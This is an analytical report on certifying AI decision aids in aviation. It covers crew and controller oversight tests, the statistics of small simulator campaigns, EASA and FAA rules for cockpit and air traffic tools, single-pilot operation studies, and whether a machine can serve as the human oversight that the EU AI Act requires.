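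| Claim (Level 1B) | Scenario | Result that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Crews can use the ranking in the time available | Correct advice in busy airspace | A crew misreads the reasons, or misses a radio call while reading them |
| Crews reject advice when its explanation reveals a fault | The first choice relies on a two-hour-old report, and the crosswind there now exceeds the aircraft's limit | A crew commits to the airport without checking the current wind |
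| Crews still find problems that the adviser misses | A notice in the crew's flight papers says the runway is closed, but the adviser lacks this information | A crew chooses the airport without consulting the notice |
| Crews can manage without the adviser | It fails while they are deciding | A crew keeps using the frozen ranking as if it were current |

Some runs should contain only good advice, or the pilots will learn to expect bad advice. The applicant should also run the closed-runway scenario with crews who have no adviser. If these crews miss the closure notice as often as crews with the adviser, the cause may be how the flight papers present it.

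Suppose one crew accepts the airport with the strong crosswind. If the pilots say afterwards that they never saw the age of the report, the display probably needs to change. If they saw it but thought two hours was recent enough, the adviser could warn them or exclude old reports. Observers would score both cases as the same error, so the debriefing is needed to choose the remedy.

Now the company changes the system so that it flies the aircraft to the first-ranked airport after thirty seconds unless a pilot presses "cancel". The learned component carries out the diversion, so the system is at Level 2A. The earlier claims still apply, and the company has to support four more.

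| Additional claim (Level 2A) | Scenario | Result that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Crews notice the countdown | It starts while one pilot is on the radio and the other is talking to the cabin crew | The aircraft begins to turn before either pilot has noticed |
| Thirty seconds is long enough to judge the advice | The same old weather report | A crew notices at once but finds the fault too late |
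| Crews can stop a diversion that has begun | The crew discovers the strong crosswind after the turn | A crew presses "cancel" but does not know which route the aircraft is now following |
| No task falls between the pilots and the system | Correct advice | The aircraft leaves its cleared route before anyone has told the controller |

A crew might take 12 seconds to finish a radio exchange, 8 seconds to read the proposal and 15 seconds to obtain the current wind. By the end of those 35 seconds, the aircraft would already have begun to turn, even though the crew had worked at a reasonable pace and made no obvious mistake. In the first version, this delay would have done no harm because the adviser would have waited.

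The company could let either pilot pause the countdown, or remove the countdown and require approval. It would have to test either change. A pause button, for example, might help only a pilot who has seen the proposal.

### What twenty perfect crews prove

Suppose 20 independent crews face the old weather report and all of them reject the airport. If a share *p* of all crews would fail in this scenario, the chance that 20 in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)²⁰. When *p* is 14%, that chance is about 5%. So by the usual 95% standard, the applicant cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 14%, or one crew in seven.

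| Crews tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% requires testing 299 crews without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If one crew fails, the number rises to 473. A typical campaign of three to five crews is far too small to show such a rate.

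Running more scenarios with the same crews does not solve the problem, because the results would not be independent. Twenty crews flying 15 scenarios each would produce 300 results, but a crew that has just caught one piece of bad advice will be more suspicious of the next. Crews from the same airline may also share a habit that makes them all succeed or all fail. The calculation covers only the scenarios tested, in a simulator, with pilots who know they are taking part in a test.

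EASA does not ask for such rates, and in its 2023 guidance it expects an applicant who offers one to show that the approach is valid. In the second issue of its concept paper on AI, EASA calls predicting the probabilities of error "impossible". The table above is consistent with this because it gives limits for only one staged situation, and nobody knows how often pilots will meet that situation or how they will behave when they do.

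The best defence of small campaigns is that they look for design flaws, and a few crews can find the flaws that affect many pilots. If a flaw would cause half of all crews to make a mistake, five crews have a 97% chance of revealing it. The chance falls to 41% for a flaw that affects one crew in ten, and to about 5% for one that affects one in a hundred. Three crews would very probably have exposed Boeing's mistaken assumption about MCAS if the simulator had also produced the alerts that pilots faced in the accidents.

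This defence works less well when safety depends on people catching the system's errors. Suppose the adviser recommends an unsuitable airport once in 1,000 diversions. If 14% of crews accept the recommendation, about one diversion in 7,000 goes to an unsuitable airport, compared with one in 100,000 if 1% accept it. A test in which none of 20 crews accepts the recommendation is consistent with both acceptance rates.

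The FAA's system safety guidance uses a yes-or-no judgement about the crew instead of a rate. Pilots and engineers have decades of experience to support that judgement for a switch and a warning light, but very little for plausible but wrong advice. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the crew's failure rate could be high. The company would do better to rely less on the crew. For instance, conventional software could remove any airport where the latest reported crosswind exceeds the aircraft's limit. The pilots would then be a second check, and the safety assessment would depend less on a failure rate that nobody can measure.

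### Checklists and tests of human oversight

The EU's AI Act raises a similar problem for human oversight in other fields. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that the system has a stop button and that its users have been trained and warned about over-reliance. In an empirical test, people would supervise the system while researchers measured whether they noticed wrong outputs and intervened.

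Checklists are cheap and consistent, but a system can satisfy every item without the oversight being effective. The thirty-second diversion system, for example, has a stop button, and its crew could have completed a course on automation bias. Tests give direct evidence, but they need specialists and money, and results from one setting may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by testing where the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

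Aviation already combines checklists with simulator scenarios to some extent. The applicant's compliance matrix works like a checklist, but its demanding entries are checked in simulator scenarios.

*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024), from the European research project HAIKU, describes 160 questions for reviewing AI designs, adapted partly from an assessment process for air traffic control. A designer, an AI developer, a user and a human-factors specialist answer them together. The team applied the questions to a tool that suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway.

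One question was whether the user could tell when an alerting situation had been resolved. The team answered "yes" because arrows on the screen marked the change of sequence, but added that some participants had missed the arrows in the first trial. Without the trial, the team would not have qualified its answer.

The review still found problems that a trial might have missed. By working through possible failures step by step, the team realised that if the connection between the AI and the display broke, controllers would not see later changes to the sequence. Each analysis typically took one to five days, so a company has time to do one before it books a simulator.

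### When does an update require new tests?

After a change to an approved design, EASA limits new human-factors work to the affected items and how they fit into the rest of the cockpit. This is reasonable for a new button, but retraining a machine-learning model may change its advice while leaving every screen and control the same. An applicant might then argue that nothing has changed for the pilots.

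In an invented example, engineers run the old and new versions of the diversion adviser on 10,000 stored cases. The old version gives bad advice in 100 cases and the new one in 60, but the old version was right in 25 of those 60. Pilots who learned when to doubt the old version would have no reason to doubt the new one in those 25 cases.

A practical first step would be to examine these new errors. If they resemble the old ones and the explanations reveal them just as clearly, the earlier trials may still apply. If they occur in different conditions, or the explanations make them more convincing, the applicant should test them with pilots. A large improvement could also justify retesting, because crews may check less carefully once errors become rare.

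No authority has set a threshold for this. Langer and colleagues also leave open how often to repeat empirical tests after updates or staff changes. An applicant could propose its own threshold in the certification programme to avoid negotiating each update separately.

### Monitoring in service

Operational data can show how pilots use a system after months of routine flights, which no simulator campaign can. EASA's concept paper asks applicants to record enough data to detect each deviation from the expected behaviour, measure how serious it was, and follow trends over long periods. This includes deviations that occur while the system is interacting with a pilot as well as those it produces alone.

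But monitoring produces evidence slowly when the event is rare. If an airline operates 100,000 flights a year, one flight in 500 diverts, and the adviser is wrong in one diversion out of 100, there would be 200 diversions and two cases of bad advice a year. The airline would need about 150 years to observe 299 cases.

Many of those cases could also go unnoticed, because if a crew accepts a poor recommendation and lands safely, the recording looks much like a success. To find them, the airline would have to compare the advice with what was known at the time, even for flights where nothing went wrong.

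Everyday behaviour may provide earlier signs. If pilots used to spend 40 seconds on a recommendation and now accept one after 5, they may have stopped checking or become better at reading the display. Airlines could investigate this by including a wrong recommendation in recurrent simulator training.

EASA's formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, may help build this experience. According to AIN, it is meant to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

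### What the machine-learning standard leaves out

The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, will help applicants show that they developed a learned component properly, but its first issue will not cover how to test the component with pilots. In slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE listed human factors as outside its scope.

The draft described in the slides covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems. It applies only to models that are trained on labelled examples and do not change in service. It also excludes components whose failure would have the most severe effects. In aircraft, the limit is assurance level C, as in EASA's concept paper. For air traffic software, the draft would allow the second-highest grade, which EASA does not yet intend to accept. A planned second edition will cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

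The standard is still a draft. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026. EUROCAE's committee page gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and guidance on use cases are due in June 2027.

A subgroup is working separately on human factors. It planned to select use cases, identify concerns about the people who use AI, and examine how developers could address them. EUROCAE describes the resulting draft report, ER-43, as an assessment of concerns, so it is unlikely to give applicants a test method with pass criteria.

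Because the work is divided, applicants have two kinds of evidence that are hard to combine. The committee judges machine-learning safety by performance thresholds and acceptable error, so engineers may be able to state how often the model is wrong. Human-factors specialists can describe how a few crews dealt with the model's mistakes, but they cannot state how often crews in general will catch them.

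## What applies to AI used by air traffic controllers?

Controllers keep aircraft apart mainly by radioing instructions to pilots. An AI tool could help them by detecting conflicts, proposing a turn, or working out the order for aircraft to use a runway. Europe has no human-factors rule for designing such tools comparable to 25.1302 for cockpits.

The main binding text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017), applies to organisations that provide air traffic services. Its section titled "specific human factors requirements" concerns psychoactive substances, stress, fatigue and rosters. In the second issue of its concept paper (March 2024), EASA acknowledged that the regulation does not require human factors to be part of equipment design or the introduction of new technology. EASA found no existing requirement covering all of air traffic management to which it could attach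 human-factors requirements for AI.

The regulation requires a provider to assess the safety of any change to its system, including the "human elements being changed". EASA interprets this as a duty to consider the effect on people from a safety perspective, but not necessarily a human-factors one. If a control centre introduces an AI tool that detects conflicts, for example, the provider has to consider what happens when the tool misses one, and may answer that the controller will notice. A human-factors assessment would test that answer, for instance by checking whether controllers still scan the traffic after months with the tool.

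The Expert Group of the Human Dimension (2022), which advises the European Commission, had already concluded that changes in air traffic management did not adequately incorporate human requirements. It called for an approach that gives people the same importance as any other part of the system.

### What the equipment rules ask for

The EU's binding Regulation 2023/1768 introduced a new approval system for ground equipment in 2023. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decisions* (2023) describes the three approval routes.

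| Route | Who vouches for the equipment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | EASA | Systems that process flight plans and radar data; voice links with pilots |
| Declaration of design compliance | An approved design or production company | Surveillance ground stations |
| Statement of compliance | The air traffic provider, or an approved company on its behalf | Arrival and departure managers; distribution of weather data |

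Equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft or prevent collisions needs certification because, according to the regulation's recitals (reproduced by Lexaris), the legislators considered it the most critical.

EASA's *Detailed Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance & Guidance Material* (2023) includes a specification on the human-machine interface for equipment on the first two routes. The equipment must alert operators to incoming messages and to failures where the intended use requires it. Operators must be able to switch it on and off, and to view, edit and send messages. An AI tool that proposes turns could meet this specification with an alert tone, an off switch and a message window. The general specifications, which apply to all equipment on these two routes, do not mention workload, situation awareness, predictable behaviour or operator error, or call for trials with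 controllers.

The same document requires that failures with severe effects be unlikely. To show this, the designer should list the ways each part could fail and trace the consequences. The guidance lists operator detection as one way to discover a failure but does not call for evidence that operators would notice. Boeing's assessment of MCAS had a similar weakness.

Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues argue in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that this kind of analysis also cannot deal well with human performance, because it does not capture how events depend on one another and develop over time. They add that an AI component's effect on safety depends on how it interacts with other systems, people and their procedures, and the conditions at the time. For example, a controller may accept a poor proposal because the last fifty were good, without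 any component having failed.

The 2023 specifications therefore did not close the gap, which EASA described in its concept paper about five months after issuing them. In December 2025, EASA proposed an update in *NPA 2025-10* (2025). EASA's summary lists the aims as safety, efficiency and proportionality, and does not mention human factors.

The general AI proposal, NPA 2025-07, is more promising because it covers human factors, but EASA still has to fit it into the rules for each sector. EASA's terms of reference for this work list the regulations it intends to amend, including those on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing. If EASA makes these amendments, a controller's AI tool would have to meet human-factors specifications that would not apply to a conventional tool for the same job, even if controllers could not tell the two apart.

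### The voluntary method

Until such rules exist, EASA refers applicants to existing material. The main document is the Human Performance Assessment Process (2018) from SESAR, the EU's research programme for modernising air traffic management. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, considers it comparable to the guidance for cockpits. Kirwan works at Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management.

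The process covers four areas: roles and responsibilities, the human-machine interface, teams and communication, and the transition to operations. The developers break each area into detailed, measurable requirements and arrange them as an argument, in which evidence for the narrow claims supports the broad ones. The table shows how this might look for an imaginary AI tool that proposes turns to resolve conflicts.

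| Area | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and responsibilities | The controller always knows who is handling each conflict | Questions during a simulation |
| Human-machine interface | The controller can judge a proposal before it is too late to use | Response times, with some wrong proposals included |
| Teams and communication | The controller of the next sector learns of the turn in time | A simulation with two neighbouring sectors |
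| Transition to operations | Controllers can still resolve conflicts when the tool fails | Trials without the tool after training |

The process produces a human-factors "case" that shows where the design follows human-factors principles, where it does not, and where it does not need to. This makes weak points easy to find, but because the process is voluntary, it does not oblige a company to fix them. An applicant for cockpit approval who found the same weakness would have to convince the authority that the design still complied with 25.1302.

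### Kirwan's requirements for human-AI teaming

SESAR's process predates the current interest in AI teammates. Kirwan has extended it with a set of requirements developed in the European research project HAIKU. The project's 160 review questions were an earlier version of these requirements.

Kirwan first used EASA's levels to consider which kinds of AI were likely in cockpits and control centres. Kirwan then reviewed seven decades of human-factors research, from early lists of what people and machines do best to recent work on automation bias, turned the lessons into requirements that designers could answer with evidence, and tried them on prototypes. Kirwan admits that the choice of research was somewhat subjective and drew on four decades of work in aviation, nuclear power and the petrochemical industry.

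| Area | Main concern | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | Involving users at every stage | 5 |
| Roles and responsibilities | Dividing tasks and keeping final authority with people | 30 |
| Sense-making | Understanding the situation and the AI's output | 44 |
| Communication | Dialogue, speech and gestures | 21 |
| Teamworking | How people and the AI work together | 11 |
| Errors and failures | Detecting odd behaviour by the AI and recovering | 13 |
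| Competencies and training | New skills | 18 |
| Organisational readiness | Staffing, acceptance, ethics and wellbeing | 25 |

Kirwan gives the total as 165 requirements, although the figures for the individual areas add up to 167. Only 51 overlap with EASA's guidance. Much of the rest concerns the organisation around the tool, which EASA's guidance largely leaves out.

One such issue is blame, because after an accident a court may ask why a controller did not recognise bad advice from an AI, or why they rejected its advice. European law protects staff who report honest mistakes, but Kirwan warns that unions may still oppose AI tools if their members could face prosecution in an area with little precedent. Fear of blame could also lead controllers to accept advice they would otherwise have questioned, if they expect to have to justify every rejection.

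Kirwan also cites an experiment on whether people should see AI as a colleague. People who were told that their AI teammate was human performed worse overall than people who knew it was an AI, and they were less willing to accept its solutions. Kirwan concludes that aviation does not need AI with a human personality. This is close to the FAA's position, even though the title of Kirwan's paper includes the word "teaming".

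### What evidence to collect, and when

Kirwan ties the requirements to technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA developed to describe how mature a technology is.

| Readiness level | What the developers should settle | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Who is in charge, and how people will interact with the AI | Discussing the concept with users |
| 3–4 | How users will make sense of the AI's output | Early prototypes and walk-throughs |
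| 5–6 | Whether people can work with it, and which errors occur | Realistic simulations with operational staff; risk studies |
| 7–9 | Whether the organisation is ready | Training, staffing and user acceptance |
| In service | Whether performance lasts | Close monitoring, especially for the first 6 to 12 months |

Levels 3 to 6 matter most because developers decide during them how the person and the AI will interact. After that, training is the main way left to improve their joint performance, and Kirwan considers it a poor remedy for a bad design.

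Kirwan doubts that ordinary simulations can reveal complacency, since nobody can yet predict from a design when users will stop checking the AI's output. Pilots and controllers in a short trial expect something to go wrong, so Kirwan suggests simulations that last for months. However, few companies could take enough controllers off duty for that long.

### Trying the requirements on prototypes

Between December 2023 and January 2025, Kirwan applied the requirements to three main prototypes, usually spending a full day with each design team. Two are for cockpits: FOCUS directs a startled pilot's attention to the right instrument, and COMBI suggests airports to divert to. The third, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), is for tower controllers.

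The review of FOCUS raised 27 issues for the team to consider. For example, the team looked again at how the display shows whether the AI is on, and at whether its cues might interfere with other alerts in an emergency. The ISA review helped mainly with details of how the controller and AI interact, and with managing errors and failures.

The design teams found the reviews useful and straightforward, but they belonged to the same research project that produced the requirements. Kirwan does not compare the reviewed designs with designs that went through an ordinary review, so it is unclear how many of the 27 issues a good specialist would have found anyway. The prototypes were also too immature to test most of the requirements on training and organisational readiness, which make up about a quarter of the set.

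### A runway sequencer in the tower

ISA is the most developed example here of an AI tool for controllers with human-factors findings, but it has only been through simulations.

ISA uses a neural network to work out the best order for arrivals and departures at an airport with one runway. It shows each aircraft's place as a number on the controller's electronic flight strips. If an arriving aircraft is flying faster than expected and there is no longer room for a departure ahead of it, ISA moves the arrival up and marks the change with an arrow. The controller can ask for an explanation.

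If the controller does nothing, ISA adopts the new order after a short time, so Kirwan places it at Level 2A. EASA places its own example, a better approach sequence in an arrival manager, at Level 1B. The timer therefore accounts for the difference in level, as it did for the diversion adviser.

Controllers in the simulations said they would probably use ISA when traffic was heavy and work without it at other times to keep up their skills. This makes sense, but they would be relying on the tool when they have the least time to check it. They also wanted specialised training. Missing the arrows, as some participants did in the first trial, matters more with a timer, because a controller who misses one may keep working to the old order after ISA has switched to the new one.

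It is unclear which approval route applies to ISA. Based on comments from its public consultation, EASA put departure managers and extended arrival managers on the lightest route because they mainly make traffic flow more efficiently. ISA has a similar purpose, so a provider might argue that it could itself vouch for ISA. But ISA also assesses whether a departure fits in front of an arrival. If that assessment is wrong and the controller does not notice, the arriving aircraft may have to abandon its landing, or two aircraft may end up too close together. That would be a reason to treat ISA as equipment for separating aircraft, which needs certification.

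### Is there a safety reason for asking less?

It is reasonable to ask for less evidence for an air traffic control tool that only reduces delays, as long as a mistake by the tool would cause delay and no other harm. A controller's tool usually cannot move an aircraft by itself. Its advice takes effect only if the controller passes it on and the pilots comply, and airliners carry a collision warning system that works without the controller. If a tool fails, the centre can also restrict the traffic entering its airspace, whereas a crew has to continue the flight.

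These protections are weaker for tools that help separate aircraft. One controller may be responsible for a dozen or more aircraft, and pilots cannot see the whole traffic picture, so they are poorly placed to catch a bad instruction. The onboard warning system may not prevent a collision either. Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite its own warning system's command to climb.

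European authorities treat the risk in air traffic control as at least as high as the risk in aircraft. The law puts air traffic control equipment in the most critical category, and EASA sets stricter limits on how critical a machine-learning component may be in control centres than in aircraft. Those limits would be hard to reconcile with an argument that a controller's tool needs less testing with people.

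The rules also differ because of their origins. The authorities wrote 25.1302 partly because confusing cockpit automation had contributed to accidents. According to EASA, the ground specifications partly restate requirements from earlier European interoperability rules, which were meant to make different countries' systems work together. Those earlier rules had little reason to cover a controller's workload.

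The current system leaves human factors to the provider, which knows its own controllers, procedures and traffic and needs to test a tool locally. But a provider that buys a finished product cannot easily change the product's explanations or the length of its timer. The designer makes those choices, and under the 2023 system the designer of critical equipment is already responsible for its software and hardware. Until EASA adds human factors to those responsibilities, a provider can make trials with controllers a condition of purchase, preferably while the design can still change.

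## What evidence is needed before pilots leave the cockpit?

Some manufacturers want fewer people in the cockpit. At first, one pilot might be allowed to sleep during the cruise, and later there might be no pilot on board. Each step removes someone whose contribution nobody needed to measure before.

### One pilot at the controls

EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in all jets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations" (eMCO), in which a crew of only two would take turns sleeping during the cruise, with the other pilot flying alone.

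The manufacturers argue that today's automation already allows one pilot to fly alone for part of a flight, and that new systems would make up for the missing pilot by reducing workload, detecting if the remaining pilot falls ill, and providing help from the ground. EASA made its rulemaking conditional on safety being at least as high as with two pilots. European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly, but the proposed solo segments would last two to two and a half hours.

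EASA commissioned a group led by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR to study mainly whether flights with solo segments could be as safe as flights with two pilots throughout. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how a normal crew handles situations ranging from a radio call to a fire, and works out what would change with one pilot. It draws on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The study was not specifically about AI, but an AI system that replaced the second pilot would have to do that pilot's work.

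### Nine crews in an A350

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain always played the resting pilot, while the other pilot flew alone. The captain waited outside the simulator without sleeping and came back a few minutes after the other pilot pressed a call button. To allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, the procedure barred the captain from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes after the call.

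In the first scenario, a passenger on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires fell ill, got worse, recovered somewhat, and then had a heart attack. Four of the nine solo pilots called the captain back after the first or second message from the cabin. The other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Some pilots said they would probably wait longer on a real flight. Many worried about waking a colleague, especially a captain, without good reason.

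One solo pilot chose to divert to Lisbon, overlooking that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. The pilot discovered the mistake only when reviewing the decision with the captain, and they went to Faro instead.

In the second scenario, the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems over the North Atlantic. All nine pilots called the captain after the first alert, as the procedure required. The solo pilots' median rating of mental demand was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 for the medical emergency in the first scenario, but two pilots gave a 10 and two gave a 0. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first failure, and noticed only because this set off another alert. Several pilots said the situation would have been far more difficult in an older aircraft.

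In eight of the 18 runs, the solo pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to return to duty. The crews later changed four of those eight choices, so the second opinion clearly made a difference, although the original choices were not necessarily bad.

The captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs, for example by calculating landing distances or discussing where to divert. This is understandable because they were wide awake, but a captain who really had been asleep might do the same, since people are poor judges of their own sleep inertia, according to the final report. A safety assessment that relied on the captain to sit and watch for 15 minutes during an emergency would depend on the kind of assumption about pilots that proved wrong in the 737 MAX.

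The researchers present the experiment as a way to find problems, not to measure how often they occur. Its conditions were also favourable in one respect, because the pilots knew that something would end the solo segment early.

### An engine fire after a nap

In the other experiment, reported in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia" and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), the resting pilots really slept. The researchers had planned to test ten crews twice each, but recruiting was difficult and only five crews took part, once each. The pilots arrived at the A320 simulator in Braunschweig at three in the morning, having slept less than four hours on average. From 6:30 the first officer slept in the cockpit while the captain flew.

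Two crews completed the full solo segment of two and a half hours. Their first officers slept for 99 minutes on average and had been awake for about an hour when an engine caught fire. For the other three crews, the segment ended after 67 minutes because their destination airport closed, and the fire started three minutes later. The researchers had sleep recordings for two of these first officers, who had been awake for about four minutes when it started.

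| Time from the start of the fire warning | First officer awake for about an hour (2 crews) | First officer just woken (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pressed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The crews were about equally fast at the urgent steps. Clearing the warning is not urgent, and much of the difference in how long that took comes from one crew that needed 11 minutes.

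However, the averages do not show that in one of the three crews with a newly woken first officer, the first officer did not feel fit to act. The captain did both jobs and still put out the fire, but had to check their own work instead of having the first officer cross-check it. The test conditions were also fairly favourable, because both recordings showed the sleepers waking from the lightest stage of sleep. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

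The captains who stayed awake also reported fatigue and increased boredom. Four of the five rated their fatigue as high during the solo segment, and several pilots believed they had nodded off for a few seconds. The experiment did not allow coffee or snacks, and the captains moved around and used the radio less than they would have liked, to avoid waking their colleague. They still rated their workload as comfortable or low. An applicant who showed only that solo flying did not overload the pilot would therefore miss the risk that the pilot has too little to do to stay alert.

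The captains were also reluctant to wake the first officer when the destination airport closed, although they quickly recognised that the procedure required it. In the A350, every pilot had followed an equally clear instruction after a technical alert. Clear criteria help, but pilots may find it easier to act on a technical alert than on a message that leaves them hours to respond.

### What the second pilot does without being asked

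A pilot can see when something is wrong with a colleague in the next seat. In a 1971 simulator study that Rutten and colleagues cite, detecting a pilot's subtle incapacitation took 90 seconds on average, with a range of 30 seconds to 4 minutes. They want any replacement for the second pilot to do as well, but they found no single instrument that can detect every form of incapacitation.

Each method of monitoring the pilot has a weakness. Eye trackers can detect drowsiness, but sunglasses or poor light may defeat them. Software could look for illogical commands, but during cruise a pilot may go a long time without needing to touch anything. Trains have devices that require the driver to respond regularly, but a similar device in a cockpit could cause false alarms or distract the pilot.

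Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes. If a pilot collapsed at a random moment between visits, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long as with a second pilot. Cabin crew might also miss a pilot who is confused but still talking, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Simons (2025) warns that a lone pilot's sudden loss of consciousness might count as a catastrophic failure, because the pilot might be unable to wake the other one in time. This would set a very high safety standard. The final report puts the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million. If that is the rate per flight hour, the systems that detect the problem, wake the other pilot and keep the aircraft safe could fail in only about one in 1,000 cases before the combined risk exceeded one in a billion. None of the methods described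 above has evidence of such reliability.

*Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), from the North American pilots' union ALPA, calls for a new way of assessing medical risk before solo segments begin. It suggests that pilots over 60 could not be certified for them.

If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. The pilot flying also cannot leave the seat while the other sleeps, but healthy pilots need the toilet a little more than every two hours on average. If the need becomes urgent before the other pilot has fully woken up, the pilot flying counts as incapacitated in the final report.

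Cross-checking may be the hardest function to replace. Rutten and colleagues think a system could check some predictable tasks, but they found no technology or procedure that could replace the second pilot's checks as a whole. An AI adviser might catch the choice of a closed airport like Lisbon, and pilots in the A350 experiment asked for something similar. But to replace cross-checking, it would also have to catch mistakes its designers had not anticipated.

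### How the study changed EASA's plans

The final report concludes that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that solo segments are dangerous. The manufacturers had not provided details of their planned systems for monitoring pilots and supporting handovers, so the researchers could not judge how well these would work. EASA adds that the conclusion is relative to the current cockpit and subject to the limits of the research.

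Whoever wants to change the rule has the burden of proof, and a regulator cannot give credit for equipment it has not seen. This applies even though a manufacturer could fairly say that nobody has tested its finished product.

The pilots' association ECA, which had opposed the idea in an earlier position paper, welcomed the result. ECA said the study validated pilots' concerns and that commercial interests were behind the proposal. It insists on two well-rested pilots in the cockpit at all times and wants new technology to complement them.

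According to the final report's economic analysis, solo segments would bring little financial benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on how long pilots may work, and it found no sign that they intended to. Under the current limits, two pilots could rest more but could not fly the longer routes that now need extra crew. Relaxing the limits could let airlines save on pilots, but some flights might then be unable to reach their destination if a solo segment ended early. Pilots in the A350 experiment feared that this would put pressure on them not to wake a colleague, which could make solo segments less safe.

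EASA has redirected its rulemaking towards advanced cockpit technology for two-pilot flights, as recorded in the 2025 edition of its European Plan for Aviation Safety. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) describes the decision as a temporary pause that followed union opposition, and predicts that Airbus will continue its research. EASA itself attributes the change to the study's results. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the EU-funded RESPONSE project is still working on support for reduced crews and on what happens when a lone pilot becomes incapacitated.

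The new plan keeps the two-pilot requirement. EASA says a future "Smart Cockpit" might eventually change that. It would take over some of the workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and protect against security threats. But these technologies would first have to be shown to improve safety in ordinary two-pilot operations.

This order makes sense because a second pilot is there if the new equipment fails. Airlines could learn, for example, how often a drowsiness detector raises a false alarm in a year of night flights. They would learn less about how pilots behave alone, because a pilot with a colleague in the next seat has someone to talk to and does not have to decide whether to wake a sleeping colleague. Even after years of good data from two-pilot flights, an applicant would need trials at night with one pilot at the controls and a colleague who is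 really asleep.

### No pilot on board

EASA deals with flights without a pilot on board under Level 3 of its AI scheme, which allows operations with the human user either remote or absent. The proposed third issue of its non-binding concept paper is the first to explore this level.

mefby's essay on the draft's opening chapters describes two kinds of oversight for this level. In "remote oversight", a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In "delegated oversight", an independent technical system does the job of a watchful human. EASA's own announcement uses neither term, so applicants should check the definitions in the draft itself and again in the final version.

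In October 2024, EASA did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050, "given the current state of AI technology". AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the human-factors questions remain.

According to mefby, the draft also offers applicants two ways to build a safety case. One is to gather real-world data in "shadow operations". A company might record the decisions its AI would make on ordinary flights, without acting on them, and compare them with the crew's. This could safely reveal many disagreements. But if the crew chooses a different route from the AI, the company can't observe what would have happened on the AI's route and would have to simulate the rest of that flight.

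The other is credit for a "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could lower its required assurance level by one step. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and the level could not fall below a set minimum. A company that claims this benefit because its system removes pilot error would also have to count the accidents that pilots prevent. Those are much harder to count because investigators document a pilot's mistake after a crash, but a pilot who corrects a wrong setting may leave no record.

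### Can a machine provide human oversight?

Mefby reports that EASA designed both kinds of oversight to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that natural persons be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Remote oversight can meet this requirement if the person has enough information, time and control. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with the text because a technical system is not a natural person.

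EASA could argue that people still oversee the system indirectly, because engineers decide when the overseeing system should intervene and an airline's operations staff could ground the fleet if something went wrong. But neither group would oversee a particular flight while it was in the air. If the operations staff could also order that flight to land, a natural person could intervene, but the arrangement would look more like remote oversight.

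A better legal argument is that the European Commission only has to take Article 14 into account when it writes aviation rules. It could therefore allow delegated oversight for some flights and explain why this protects people as well as a human supervisor would. That would adapt Article 14, because delegated oversight without any person does not meet its literal wording.

There is a reasonable safety argument for having a machine supervise instead of a pilot. A machine does not get bored, and engineers can run it through thousands of simulated emergencies to measure how often it intervenes too late or when it shouldn't. A test campaign with pilots might include five crews. For a rule that engineers can state exactly, such as keeping a minimum distance from terrain, a machine may well be the better supervisor.

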